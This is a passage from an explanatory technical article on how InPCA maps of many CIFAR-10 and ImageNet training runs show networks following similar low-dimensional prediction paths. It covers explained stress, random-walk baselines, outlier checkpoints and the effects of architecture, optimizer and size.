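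This matters for the published pictures because the second axis of the CIFAR-10 map is negative. Mao and colleagues report that well-trained checkpoints appear more than 4 units from truth, although their Bhattacharyya distance from it is below 0.2. The distance computed from the first three axes alone is negative, and the remaining axes make up the difference. In the ImageNet map, which has only 792 checkpoints, the first three axes are all positive. Mao and colleagues noticed that this tends to happen when a map contains few checkpoints. D is therefore a better guide than the picture to whether two particular checkpoints are close.

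With all its axes, the map reproduces every entry of D exactly. From the formula for W, and because a checkpoint is at distance zero from itself, the row averages cancel:

$$W_{uu} + W_{vv} - 2W_{uv} = D_{uv}$$

Since W is the sum of the terms $\lambda_k U_{uk}U_{vk}$, the left side also equals

$$\sum_k \lambda_k (U_{uk}-U_{vk})^2 = \sum_k \operatorname{sign}(\lambda_k)\,(X_{uk}-X_{vk})^2$$

The argument works for any symmetric table with zeros on its diagonal, even one filled with random numbers, so the exact fit is not evidence that the checkpoints have anything in common. The evidence has to come from how few axes are enough for a good approximation.

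### How much a few axes keep

Mao and colleagues measure this by the explained stress. For the first d axes, it is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d}\lambda_k^2}{\sum_{k}\lambda_k^2}}$$

The fraction under the root compares the centered matrix W with what remains of it after subtracting the part that the first d axes reproduce. The size, or norm, of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Sorting the eigenvalues by size makes the remainder as small as possible for d axes.

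In the worked example, the remainder after one axis has norm 0.099 and W has norm 0.813, so one axis explains 88% of the stress. Mao and colleagues report that three axes explain 76% on CIFAR-10, which means that the remainder has 24% of the norm of W. The square of 0.24 is about 0.06, so the same result could be reported as 94% of the sum of squares. Ordinary PCA usually reports explained variance, which is a ratio of plain sums of eigenvalues. Negative eigenvalues would make this third measure hard to interpret.

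Computing explained stress requires only the largest few of the 151,407 eigenvalues, because the sum of all the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of W. The main obstacle is memory, since W takes up about 180 gigabytes at standard precision. Mao and colleagues kept their matrices on disk and loaded parts into memory as needed.

Explained stress concerns the centered matrix. A companion measure, the explained pairwise distance, checks the distances themselves:

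$$1 - \frac{\sum_{u,v}\left|D_{uv} - \|X_u - X_v\|^2\right|}{\sum_{u,v} D_{uv}}$$

Here $\|X_u-X_v\|^2$ is the distance given by the chosen axes, with the negative axes subtracted. In the example, axis 1 alone gives the correct distance between A and C but places B 0.404 from each of them instead of 0.256, so it explains 86% of the pairwise distance. The two measures agree in this example but can differ widely. For the CIFAR-10 test images, the first three axes explain 63% of the stress, while the first ten explain only 56% of the pairwise distance.

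Both measures and the axes depend on which checkpoints go into the map. Saving twice as many checkpoints from early training moves the centre towards ignorance and gives early differences more weight. Mao and colleagues describe a weighted version of InPCA that gives the same map as repeating chosen checkpoints would, but keeps the matrix the same size. It uses weighted averages in the centering, multiplies each column of W by the weight of its checkpoint before finding the eigenvectors, and then rescales the eigenvectors. One could use it to test whether a result depends on when the checkpoints were saved.

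### Placing new networks in an existing map

A new network does not require a new map. One computes its distances to the m checkpoints already in the map and centers them with the old averages. If $r_w$ is the new network's average distance to the old checkpoints, then

$$W_{wu} = -\tfrac12\left(D_{wu} - r_w - r_u + g\right), \qquad X_{wk} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\lambda_k)}{\sqrt{|\lambda_k|}}\sum_{u=1}^{m} W_{wu}U_{uk}$$

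Suppose a fourth checkpoint in the hand-worked example predicts (0.9, 0.1). Its distances are 0.025 from A, 0.112 from B and 0.893 from C. The formula places it between A and B, at 0.342 on axis 1 and −0.137 on axis 2, which is 0.009 too close to each of the three points. Matching the distances exactly would require a third axis, and a map built from three points has only two.

The formula that Mao and colleagues print omits $\operatorname{sign}(\lambda_k)$, so on negative axes it produces a mirror image of the original coordinates. The fourth checkpoint, for example, would land at +0.137, beyond A. This is a problem only if points placed with this formula are mixed with points from the original calculation.

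Placement also makes larger collections manageable, because the axes can be built from a subset of the checkpoints and the rest added afterwards. Mao and colleagues mention this option but did not need it. They used a variant to draw training and test predictions in one picture, although the two belong to different prediction spaces. They computed the axes from the training images, then placed each network by its distances on the test images, still using the training averages for centering. This method, which they call somewhat peculiar, requires the same networks in both sets of predictions and similar averages. Ten axes built this way preserved 52% of the pairwise distance between test predictions, compared with 56% for axes built from the test images themselves.

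### How many images are enough

Mao and colleagues also built maps from samples of 5,000, 500 and 50 of the 50,000 training images. They then placed all the checkpoints in these maps using the checkpoints' full distances, and measured how much of the pairwise distance each map preserved. Even 50 images gave nearly the same result as the whole training set. The prediction space for 50 images in ten classes still has 450 dimensions, so the small sample did not force the map to be low-dimensional.

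So few images can suffice because each entry of D is an average over images. The error in an average from a random sample depends on the size of the sample and on how much the images differ, and hardly at all on how many images were left out. Averages over 50 images are accurate enough for the large distances that determine the main axes, but they are a poor basis for claims about small differences, such as those between two runs of one architecture. Small samples of test images also worked less well, and maps built from as few as 10 test images were more diffuse.

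For ImageNet, Mao and colleagues used 50,000 of the 1.28 million training images. They also got a similar map when they shortened the list of 1,000 class probabilities by multiplying it by a random matrix whose columns each add up to 1.

### What other kinds of map show

Ordinary PCA on the same probabilities gives higher percentages. When Mao and colleagues replaced the Bhattacharyya distance with the squared Euclidean distance between probabilities, averaged over images, three dimensions explained 91% of the variance on the training images and 86% on the test images. This supports the claim that the path is low-dimensional, because the result does not depend on one unusual distance.

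A higher percentage does not make PCA a better map than InPCA, because the two percentages are calculated from different tables of distances. The squared Euclidean distances between the three predictions A, B and C are 0.480, 0.480 and 1.921. Predictions with these distances lie on a straight line, so PCA explains 100% with one axis, while InPCA explains 88%. PCA's percentage is higher here because its distance takes less account of how close a prediction is to certainty.

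On the real checkpoints, trajectories of different architectures nearly coincide under the Bhattacharyya distance but separate clearly in the PCA picture. The geodesic from ignorance to truth is far from every trajectory, but it does not look far away in the PCA picture. PCA also hides a cloud of anomalous checkpoints and the small differences between networks late in training. It remains a natural choice for quantities that are not probabilities. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) uses InPCA for the next-token probabilities of a small Llama language model and PCA for its internal activations.

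The isKL map is built the same way as InPCA but starts from symmetrized KL divergences. In smaller experiments, Mao and colleagues found that its first three axes explained slightly more of the stress than InPCA's. The map cannot show truth, because truth is infinitely far away under this divergence.

Two popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are less suitable for this question because they distort long distances to keep each point's near neighbours close. Whether two runs follow one path across prediction space depends on those long distances. Quinn and colleagues compared InPCA with t-SNE and another local method, diffusion maps, on 50,000 versions of the standard model of cosmology, using the same distances for all three. In every map, the first axis followed the strength of the early universe's density fluctuations. The second InPCA axis followed the expansion rate of the universe and the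 second diffusion axis followed a different parameter, while the t-SNE map showed only the fluctuations. Results from t-SNE also depend on a random seed and several settings.

In the published InPCA pictures, the points are data, but Mao and colleagues drew the smooth curves through them by hand to guide the reader, so the curves' smoothness is not evidence about the training paths.

### Could random walks produce the same picture?

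A low-dimensional picture of one training run is weak evidence of anything, because a path with no structure gives one too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a walk that takes each step in a new random direction. In the limit of many steps and even more dimensions, the share of the variance on PCA axis k is

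$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first axis therefore accounts for 61%, the first two for 76% and the first twelve for 95%. This happens because each position includes all the earlier steps. Positions close together in time share most of their history, so most of the spread is between the early and late parts of the walk.

The projected path is also smooth. Its position on axis k after t of n steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n), so plotting the second axis against the first gives a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then recorded the weights of a ResNet-50 during training on ImageNet. The variance was distributed across the axes much as in a random walk, but the first axis had a larger share, as it would if the walk also drifted steadily in one direction.

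Single runs can be reduced to even fewer dimensions. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026) used classical multidimensional scaling to reduce the weight path of a digit classifier with about 50,000 weights to a single coordinate. That coordinate still showed whether runs from two nearly identical starting points would diverge.

By the measure that Mao and colleagues use, a single random walk scores 92% in three axes, which is higher than their 76%. But their map contains thousands of runs, and independent walks do not share axes. In a space with enough dimensions, two walks from the same starting point move in almost perpendicular directions, so each one adds its own axes. Extending the calculation of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein to several walks of equal length gives the following:

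| Independent walks from one starting point | Variance in three axes | Explained stress in three axes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 92% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 2,296 | 0.1% | 0.06% |

The share of the variance falls in proportion to the number of walks, as Mao and colleagues saw when they pooled the weights of runs with different initializations. The predictions behave differently, so independent walks cannot explain the shared map.

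It is harder to rule out that the runs wander randomly around a shared direction, since they all start near ignorance and head for truth. Suppose 2,296 random walks share a drift whose squared length is six times the average squared distance the random steps cover. The drift then accounts for only half of the average squared distance between two points, and the rest is unshared scatter in a huge number of directions. A single axis still explains 98% of the stress, because almost every entry of W compares points from two different walks, and scatter perpendicular to the drift adds almost nothing to those entries. The scatter does add to the distances in D, so the explained pairwise distance is only 50%.

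High explained stress over many runs therefore shows that the runs share a small number of directions, but it does not show how closely they stay together. Similarly, Mao and colleagues found in an experiment with synthetic data that the complete trajectories of 200 networks lay near a low-dimensional surface, although the networks' predictions at one early moment of training did not.

Counting axes also can't establish whether the runs follow the same path or only start and end at the same points. Under the Bhattacharyya distance, even the geodesic from ignorance to truth bends across several axes, much as the one-parameter family of coins does. To distinguish these cases, one has to measure how far apart the runs are at equal progress and how far they are from the geodesic.

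## The image-classification experiment and the dimension it found

Mao and colleagues trained six kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The training and analysis took about 60,000 GPU hours. The two less familiar CIFAR-10 designs are AllCNN, a plain stack of five convolutional layers, and ConvMixer, a convolutional network with unusually large filters. The table gives the size of each network and the median error over its runs.

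| Data | Architecture | Weights (millions) | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 3.8 | 1.5% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AllCNN | 0.4 | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small ResNet | 0.3 | 0.6% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large ResNet | 43.9 | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvMixer | 0.6 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 9.5 | 0.3% | 32.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 11.6 | 22.7% | 31.9% |
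| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 15.8% | 25.2% |
| ImageNet | ViT-S | 22 | 16.6% | 41.5% |

### How the runs differed

Mao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam, and SGD with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They used batches of 200, 500 or 1,000 images, with and without weight decay, and with and without random cropping and flipping of the images. They set the initial step size in proportion to the batch size, from 0.1 for the smallest batches to 0.5 for the largest with both kinds of SGD, and reduced it to zero over the run. Most runs lasted 200 epochs.

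Each configuration had up to ten runs, each with a different random seed. The published count of 2,296 configurations counts every run separately. There were at most 312 configurations if differences in seed are ignored.

The ImageNet experiment was much smaller, with 792 checkpoints from 13 runs, five of each ResNet and three of the vision transformer. Each architecture had only one training recipe. The ResNets trained for 40 epochs using SGD with Nesterov momentum, while the transformers trained for 200 epochs using a variant of Adam and heavier data augmentation. The experiment therefore tests whether the CIFAR-10 result carries over to larger images and a hundred times as many classes, but it provides little evidence about the effect of optimizers or regularization. It also can't separate the effect of the transformer's architecture from that of its recipe.

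### How many dimensions the checkpoints need

Mao (2025), in *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, gives the explained stress for five numbers of axes:

| Predictions | 1 axis | 3 axes | 10 axes | 25 axes | 50 axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 40% | 76% | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 27% | 63% | 78% | 88% | 95% |
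| ImageNet, training images | 69% | 84% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| ImageNet, test images | 65% | 84% | 93% | 95% | 96% |

A map of all the CIFAR-10 checkpoints could need up to 151,406 axes, but a map with only fifty reproduces the centered distance matrix with an error of 2% of the matrix's norm. The prediction space for ImageNet has about 50 million dimensions.

Three dimensions are a reasonable number to use when drawing the CIFAR-10 map, though the surface extends into more. Based on the first row of the table, the second and third eigenvalues average about 49% of the first, the fourth to tenth about 9%, the next fifteen about 4%, and the next twenty-five about 1.4%. The sharpest drop comes after the third eigenvalue.

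An eigenvalue measures squared spread, so the widths of the surface are proportional to the square roots of these numbers. They come to roughly 70%, 30%, 20% and 12% of the width along the first axis. Mao and colleagues describe the surface as a hyper-ribbon, physicists' term for a shape that is long in one direction and narrower in each one after that. It is fair to call this ribbon "effectively low-dimensional" but not "three-dimensional", because its width along a typical axis between the 26th and the 50th is still about an eighth of its width along the first.

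The 84% for ImageNet in three axes is evidence that its 13 runs share something, but the 96% in fifty axes is not. By the same calculation as for the larger collections of walks above, thirteen independent random walks would score only about 13% in three axes but 98% in fifty, because nearly four axes per walk is enough to fit most of the walks separately. For CIFAR-10, both figures are informative, because 2,296 independent walks would score only about 1% in fifty axes.

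### What the axes track

The first axis of the CIFAR-10 map mostly orders checkpoints by their distance to truth, which is half their loss. A network moves along this axis as it learns. The second axis counts negatively toward the distance between checkpoints, and the third counts positively. Mao and colleagues interpret the three axes together but do not give the second or third a simple meaning of its own.

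Every run starts near ignorance and most end near truth, so one natural direction is the straight line between those two points. A second is the direction in which runs leave ignorance, and a third is the direction in which they arrive at truth. If the second and third are about the same for all runs, these three directions should describe most of the surface.

To test this, Mao and colleagues built a map from only four points, which can define at most three axes. Two of the points were ignorance and truth. The other two were weighted averages of checkpoints from early and late in training, with the most weight given to checkpoints whose progress was near a chosen value. They then placed the real checkpoints on these axes, using the method for adding new networks to an existing map.

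They first tried this on AllCNN runs with all three optimizers and ten seeds, centering the two averages at progress 0.3 and 0.7. The four-point map preserved about as much of the pairwise distance as the original map, and the signs of the leading axes agreed. They then removed checkpoints more than 2 from truth and repeated the test on all architectures, with the averages centered at 0.2 and 0.8. The new map preserved about as much of the pairwise distance as the first eight axes of the original, and the architectures kept their relative positions. Its three leading axes all counted positively, unlike in the full map, which is another reason not to read much into the sign of an axis.

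The test supports the view that the surface is a bundle of similarly bent curves between two fixed points. It does not explain the bend, because two of the four points are averages of the checkpoints that the map is meant to describe. Mao and colleagues suspect that networks learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last.

### The geodesic is a different path in the same few dimensions

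All the runs curve away from the geodesic between ignorance and truth. They are close to it at low and high progress, because they start near one end and finish near the other, but every architecture is far from it in between. A network on the geodesic would learn all the images at the same rate, whereas real networks get some right long before others.

The top few axes also capture most of the geodesic, although no run follows it. Mao and colleagues use this to argue that the low dimension is not a direct consequence of first-order optimization. First-order methods, such as SGD and Adam, choose their steps using only gradients. The geodesic is the path of natural gradient descent, which uses the Fisher metric to correct the gradient for how strongly each change of weights affects the predictions.

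This correspondence is exact for an idealized model that starts at ignorance and can produce any predictions. In a short time dt, natural gradient descent on the cross-entropy raises the probability p of the correct label by (1 − p)dt and shrinks the probabilities of all wrong labels by the same proportion. Since the predictions for every image start from the same probabilities, they all advance at the same rate, as on the geodesic. If the leading axes could represent only the paths that first-order methods take, this path would lie mostly outside them.

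The argument is limited because it concerns a single ideal curve, the geodesic. A real network trained by natural gradient descent might not follow it, because the network can only make predictions that its architecture can express. The geodesic also has the same end points as the training runs, so it was bound to share at least the direction from one end to the other. Still, it is an example of a path that fits the axes well but is far from every run on the map.

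### Predictions on test images

On the CIFAR-10 test images, three axes explain 63% of the stress, compared with 76% on the training images. The runs again start together and share a few directions, but different architectures separate more clearly and finish in different places.

The median test error is 39.7% for fully connected networks and 9.6% for large ResNets. Two networks with these error rates must give different answers on at least 30% of the test images, so their paths on those images cannot end at the same point. On the training images, nearly all the networks reach almost zero error, and the loss pushes their predictions towards the same corner of prediction space, which it does not do on the test images.

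Among networks with a training error of 10% or less, Mao and colleagues found final checkpoints up to 0.58 from truth on the test images, but no more than 0.02 on the training images. Ignorance, or uniform guessing, is 1.15 from truth, about twice as far as the worst of these networks on the test images. A distance of 0.58 corresponds to a cross-entropy loss of 1.16. Confident mistakes can account for much of that loss, so the network may still predict most images well.

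Networks of the same architecture still make similar predictions on images they were not trained on. Mao and colleagues conclude that fully connected networks make the same kind of mistakes, and that convolutional networks generally classify the same images correctly. This is stronger evidence of shared learning than agreement on the training images, because the training labels do not determine the predictions on new images.

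Runs with the same architecture do not always stay together on the test map. The fully connected networks and the vision transformers each split into two branches, one for runs trained with cropped and flipped images and one for runs trained without them. The convolutional networks split only slightly, probably because a convolutional filter responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in the image, so these networks learn less from random crops.

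Test error also doesn't determine where a network is on this map. Fully connected networks with test errors of 30–40% can lie far apart, some on the main surface and some on different branches. ConvMixer networks that eventually reach a low test error make much more similar predictions, even while their errors are still intermediate. Mao and colleagues suggest that architectures with strong built-in assumptions about images, such as convolutional networks, cover a smaller part of prediction space.

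Progress values alone make training and test behaviour look more alike than they are. Across the experiment, progress on the training images and progress on the test images are almost perfectly correlated, with an R² of 0.99, but two networks with equal progress on the test images can make different mistakes.

For ImageNet, the training and test rows of the stress table are nearly identical, probably because the networks did not fit their training images completely, so their predictions on the two sets differ less. Their runs stop at a progress of about 0.9 even on the training images. In the ImageNet map, the two ResNets stay close together and the transformer follows a separate path.

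### Checkpoints off the surface

Some checkpoints lie well away from the main surface. The most visible group is a cloud of about 1,500 checkpoints, or 1% of the total, near ignorance. They misclassify 90% of the images, as uniform guessing does, but their predictions are not uniform. Their distance from truth is more than 2, compared with 1.15 for ignorance. Their loss is therefore above 4, while uniform guessing would give 2.3. A network that confidently assigned almost every image to one class would produce similar results.

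These checkpoints come from 370 runs, about one run in six. Over 85% of them belong to 145 runs, roughly nine each. The other 225 runs made only a brief detour, averaging about one checkpoint each.

Early in training, the outlying checkpoints come from the two kinds of SGD with large batches, and these account for about 35% of the outliers. Mao and colleagues describe the batches as larger than 500 images, and the only such size they tried was 1,000. They scaled the step size with the batch size, so these runs also took the largest steps, and the experiment does not show whether the batch size or the step size made them outliers. Large steps seem the more likely cause, since a few overlong steps at the start could easily produce confident wrong answers.

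Most of the outliers later in training came from networks trained with Adam, and these make up about 55% of the total. Adam also produced most of the outliers among the ConvMixers and both sizes of ResNet. No AllCNN checkpoint was in the cloud. Mao and colleagues speculate that Adam's outliers may be related to its tendency to give worse test errors than SGD on images, but they did not test this.

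Over half of the runs that strayed in this way eventually reached zero training error. Mao and colleagues say that further training is enough to bring such networks back to the surface. That is true of the runs that recovered, but the rest had not reached zero training error by the end, and there is no evidence that more epochs would have brought them back.

One conspicuous cluster of apparent outliers on the map consists of ConvMixer checkpoints, most with errors below 10%, that look spread out mainly because InPCA magnifies small differences in their probabilities. Other scattered checkpoints have very different errors and are more than 0.15 from each of three reference points on the geodesic, so their spread reflects real differences.

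### Runs that are missing from the map

Mao and colleagues began with 3,120 runs, 520 for each CIFAR-10 architecture, and kept 2,296 after excluding the 824 (26%) in which training failed. They attribute the failures to numerical errors during the weight updates and say the excluded networks' error never fell below 90%. Vision transformers and large ResNets failed most often, so the map contains fewer of them.

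Leaving out failed runs could make the runs look more alike than a complete sample would, because the choice depends on the outcome of training. It is still reasonable, and a run whose numbers overflow may have no valid predictions to compare. A network stuck at uniform guessing would have stayed at one end of the surface and changed the map very little, while one that became confidently wrong and never recovered would have added to the outliers. Mao and colleagues do not say how many failures were of each kind.

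The researchers also chose the architectures and settings before training so that most training methods could fit every training image. The finding therefore applies to networks that can learn the task and do train. The experiment doesn't show what happens to networks that are too small for their data. Some runs still fit the training images imperfectly, including a quarter of the vision transformers, which finished with training errors above 18.6%.

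As described earlier, a default setting of batch normalization puts an untrained ResNet-50 almost as far from ignorance as truth is. Batch normalization's running estimates settle within 5 to 10 updates, so the problem barely affects ordinary training, but it can mislead anyone who studies the first few steps. Mao and colleagues found the cause after they had collected their ImageNet runs, and they left the first checkpoint of each run out of the pictures. The ImageNet map is therefore not evidence that those networks, as implemented, began near ignorance.

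Even the CIFAR-10 runs start only loosely near ignorance. Mao and colleagues report an initial distance from ignorance of less than 0.6 on the test images, about half the distance from ignorance to truth. This is an upper limit, and most runs may start much closer.

The networks are also small by 2026 standards. The largest has 43.9 million weights, while large language models have billions. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. The smallest and largest networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment are both ResNets, but the experiment included only one size of each other architecture.

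### No independent replication so far

As of December 2026, no group outside the original collaboration appears to have repeated either experiment. Mao's thesis presents the same data, and largely the same team wrote the later theory of linear models. Jiménez-González and colleagues cite the result as evidence that training has few effective dimensions, but in their own experiments they studied the paths of weights.

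*Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) applied InPCA to Llama 2 language models as they estimated a probability distribution from numbers in their prompt. Two axes preserved about 90% of the pairwise Bhattacharyya distances. This shows that InPCA is useful outside the study of training, but because the models' weights did not change, it is not evidence about whether different networks train along one path.

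A replication could use less computation than the original. Mao and colleagues have published their code and data, so others can check the distances and maps without training any networks. A new test could place a few dozen CIFAR-10 runs in the existing map, using architectures and optimizers that the original left out. To do more than repeat the original, it should include every run that produces valid predictions, even if the network never learns the task.

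## Which design choices change the path

Two runs can lie on the same low-dimensional surface and still take different routes across it. To see whether they do, Mao and colleagues measured the distance between whole runs, grouped the runs by that distance, and looked at which design choices the runs in each group shared.

### Grouping whole runs

They used the trajectory distance defined earlier, which is the average Bhattacharyya distance between two runs at equal progress. They first averaged the predictions of runs that differed only in initialization, so that each configuration had a single trajectory. Then they applied hierarchical clustering, which starts with each configuration in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left. The result is a tree, called a dendrogram, in which the height of each join shows the distance between the merged groups.

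The main groups correspond to kinds of architecture. The convolutional networks (AllCNN, ConvMixer and both ResNets) form one cluster, and the fully connected networks and vision transformers form another. Each cluster is about 0.1 across, compared with the reference value of about 0.15 that Mao and colleagues give for the distance between two different configurations.

The clustering included only runs that reached zero training error. In four of the six architectures, the median run ended with some training error, so a strict reading of this rule would exclude at least half of each architecture's runs. None of the ImageNet networks reached zero error, so the clustering covers only CIFAR-10. Configurations that usually fail to fit the data might follow other paths that this analysis would miss.

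### Ranking the choices

Mao and colleagues also trained a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, to estimate the distance between two trajectories. Its inputs were the design choices behind each trajectory and the trajectory's distance from the geodesic. They then ran a permutation test, which shuffles the values of one input and measures how much worse the predictions get. Shuffling the architecture worsened the predictions most, followed by batch size and optimizer. The table combines this ranking with their other observations.

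| Choice | Effect on the path over the training images | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Largest; separates the main clusters | Different final test errors |
| Optimizer | Second; Adam's paths group together among convolutional networks only | Nesterov momentum is faster very early, but the lead disappears |
| Batch size and step size | Small within an architecture | Large batches with large steps produce early outliers |
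| Weight decay | Small | Lower final progress |
| Augmentation | Small, but the main difference among fully connected networks and transformers | More scatter between runs late in training |
| Size (ResNets only) | Small | The larger network gets further per update |
| Initialization | Runs lie about 0.05 from their average | No difference in speed |

Batch size ranks high in the random forest, yet runs with different batch sizes have quite similar trajectories. These results are compatible because the forest ranks the influences but doesn't measure how large they are. The experiment also can't separate the effects of batch size and step size, because the two rose together for each optimizer. The finding that step size matters little therefore applies only when step size changes along with batch size.

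The ranking also depends on how widely each choice varied. The architectures ranged from plain fully connected layers to transformers, whereas weight decay was either off or at one fixed value for each optimizer. A much stronger weight decay might have had more effect. The distances are also not independent, because each trajectory appears in many pairs, so a test that treats them as independent would overstate the significance, reported as p < 10⁻⁶. The ranking is more credible than the significance level, because architecture also comes first in the clustering.

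The CIFAR-10 comparison did not vary the training data, since every network learned from the same images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, varied both the optimizer and the training data in language models. They trained a model with 124 million weights using six optimizers, with the same initialization and the same text in the same order. They compared the models' losses across many batches of unseen text, after subtracting each model's average loss. After 2,000 steps, all five other optimizers had an agreement above 0.95 with the Adam-trained model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Moderate changes to the architecture also preserved the pattern of losses across batches, but training on text from a different source could change it substantially.

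This supports the view that the optimizer has little effect on what is easy or hard for a network. But it is weaker agreement than a small distance in prediction space, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), and averaging over a batch hides differences between individual tokens.

### How close the paths are

Runs of one configuration with different initializations form a tube around their average. Mao and colleagues measured the tube width as the distance from each run to that average at equal progress. On the training images, the median width is about 0.05 throughout training, or about 4% of the distance between ignorance and truth, which is 1.15. A cluster of architectures is about 9% of that distance across.

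These percentages make the paths look closer together than they are, because the Bhattacharyya distance behaves much like a squared length. Taking square roots gives a tube width of about 20% of the distance from ignorance to truth, and a cluster diameter of about 30%.

For the same reason, if their deviations are independent, two runs are about twice as far from each other as from their common average. Two initializations of one configuration are therefore typically about 0.1 apart, roughly the diameter of a whole cluster. Part of this may come from how the runs are averaged, because the arithmetic mean of several networks' probabilities lies visibly off the surface in the InPCA map and so isn't quite a typical member of the group.

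Differences between configurations are still detectable, because averaging several runs removes most of the random scatter. Cutting the tree at a height of 0.05 puts nearly every configuration in its own group, except for some AllCNNs and a few fully connected and ConvMixer networks. With ten runs per configuration, initialization alone would separate two averages by only about 0.01.

Runs group by architecture even without averaging. Mao and colleagues showed this with another InPCA map, in which each point was a whole run and two axes explained 63.6% of the stress. The runs probably group this way because random initialization pushes them in many unrelated directions, while a change of architecture shifts them all in a similar direction.

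To judge whether 0.1 is small, consider an extreme case. Suppose two networks learn ten-class images one at a time, each in its own random order, and jump from uniform guessing to certainty on each image. We compare them whenever they have learned the same number of images. Their predictions differ by 1.15 on each image that only one of them has learned, and such images make up a third of the total on average over the whole run, so the average distance is 0.38. Real networks become certain more gradually, so this is only a rough benchmark, but paths 0.1 or 0.15 apart are clearly closer than they would be if the networks learned the images in unrelated orders.

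The networks follow the same path in the sense that, at equal progress, they have learned largely the same things about the same images. Their paths still differ measurably by architecture, and these differences are larger than chance variation between averaged runs.

### The paths on test images

On the test images, architecture again has the most influence, but the trajectories are generally further apart. Augmentation also matters more, since it splits the fully connected networks and the vision transformers into the two branches described earlier.

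On the test images, tube widths increase slightly with progress and differ more between architectures than on the training images. The geodesic is also further away than on the training images, and about equally far from every architecture. On the training images, AllCNN stays closest to the geodesic and the large ResNet is furthest from it.

### A larger network gets further per update

The small and large ResNets have similar trajectories, although the large one has about 146 times as many weights, with 16 layers instead of 10 and eight times as many channels in each block. After the same number of updates, the large network has made more progress towards truth, whichever optimizer it uses. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 also makes more progress than ResNet-18 with the same training recipe. Mao and colleagues conclude that the two sizes make the same kind of predictions but the larger network learns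 faster.

Faster here means in fewer updates, and each update of the larger network takes much more computation. The evidence comes from only one pair of ResNets per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the two paths differ late in training, when the large ResNet has unusually high progress for its error. The clusters for the two network sizes are harder to tell apart on the test images than on the training images, which supports the claim that both sizes learn similar things. But that comparison includes only small ResNets that fitted every training image, and these may resemble large networks more than a typical small ResNet does.

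An earlier paper, *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023), compared networks that differed only in width, the number of units or channels per layer. The networks were trained with μP, which adjusts the initial weights and step sizes so that networks of different widths learn at comparable rates. On CIFAR-5m, a set of several million artificial images resembling CIFAR-10, ResNets with a width of at least 128 had nearly the same loss at every training step and also agreed in their predictions on individual test images.

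On ImageNet and text, the networks agreed early in training, but the narrower ones later fell behind. They were compared at equal training time, without correcting for speed, which makes this comparison stricter in that respect than the one between the two ResNets. The result suggests that part of the large ResNet's lead may come from using the same step size for both networks. The networks agreed less when they saw the same images repeatedly, as in ordinary CIFAR-10 training. Performance on the training images then kept changing with width even among the widest networks, although performance on test images converged.

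### Loss curves that coincide after rescaling

More recent work has found that networks of different sizes can share one loss curve. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights on chess games and artificial images. Each model trained for the length that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. Write L(t, S) for the loss of a model with S weights after t tokens, t*(S) for the best training length, and L₀ for the estimated loss that no model can go below. The rescaled curve is

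$$\ell(x,S)=\frac{L(x\,t^*(S),S)-L_0}{L(t^*(S),S)-L_0}$$

where x is the fraction of training completed. The curves for all sizes nearly coincided. When the step size fell to zero over the run, the differences between sizes were smaller than the random variation between runs of a single size for much of training.

A simple formula for the loss explains why this can happen. With a constant step size, the losses closely followed $L = L_0 + t^{-\mu} + S^{-\nu}$, in suitable units. The amount of computation is proportional to tS. Minimizing the loss for a fixed amount gives $\mu t^{-\mu} = \nu S^{-\nu}$, so at the end of training the two terms are in the same ratio r = ν/μ for every size. Substituting this into the rescaled curve gives

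$$\ell(x,S)=\frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1}$$

which does not depend on S. Before rescaling, the larger model still ends with a lower loss.

Larger models behave similarly under stricter conditions. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the curves of language models with about 100 million to 3.9 billion weights coincided when the models had the same number of training tokens per weight, the same step-size schedule, and the same fraction of the run over which the optimizer effectively averages its updates. The Llama 2 models differed in these respects, and their published curves did not coincide. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported that curves also coincided in this way for image generators with 60 million to 2 billion weights.

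Optimizer settings are important in these studies but have little influence on CIFAR-10 paths. The two findings are consistent because a loss curve plotted against time shows how fast a model learns, whereas comparing runs at equal progress removes differences in speed. The loss is also a single number, so two models can have the same loss curve while learning different examples first. Scaling collapse therefore shows that the pace of learning is regular across sizes, but it is not direct evidence that models share a path of predictions.

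*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models of different sizes agree on particular examples. It compares language models with 37 million and 760 million weights, trained on a range of datasets. A dataset that gave the small model a lower loss on a given task usually did the same for the large one. This held for many individual examples as well as for averages, although the correlation was slightly weaker on some tasks when the gap in computation was larger. The result is evidence that models of different sizes learn similarly from data, but it covers only finished models and doesn't trace their paths during training.

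### Could better training let a small network catch up?

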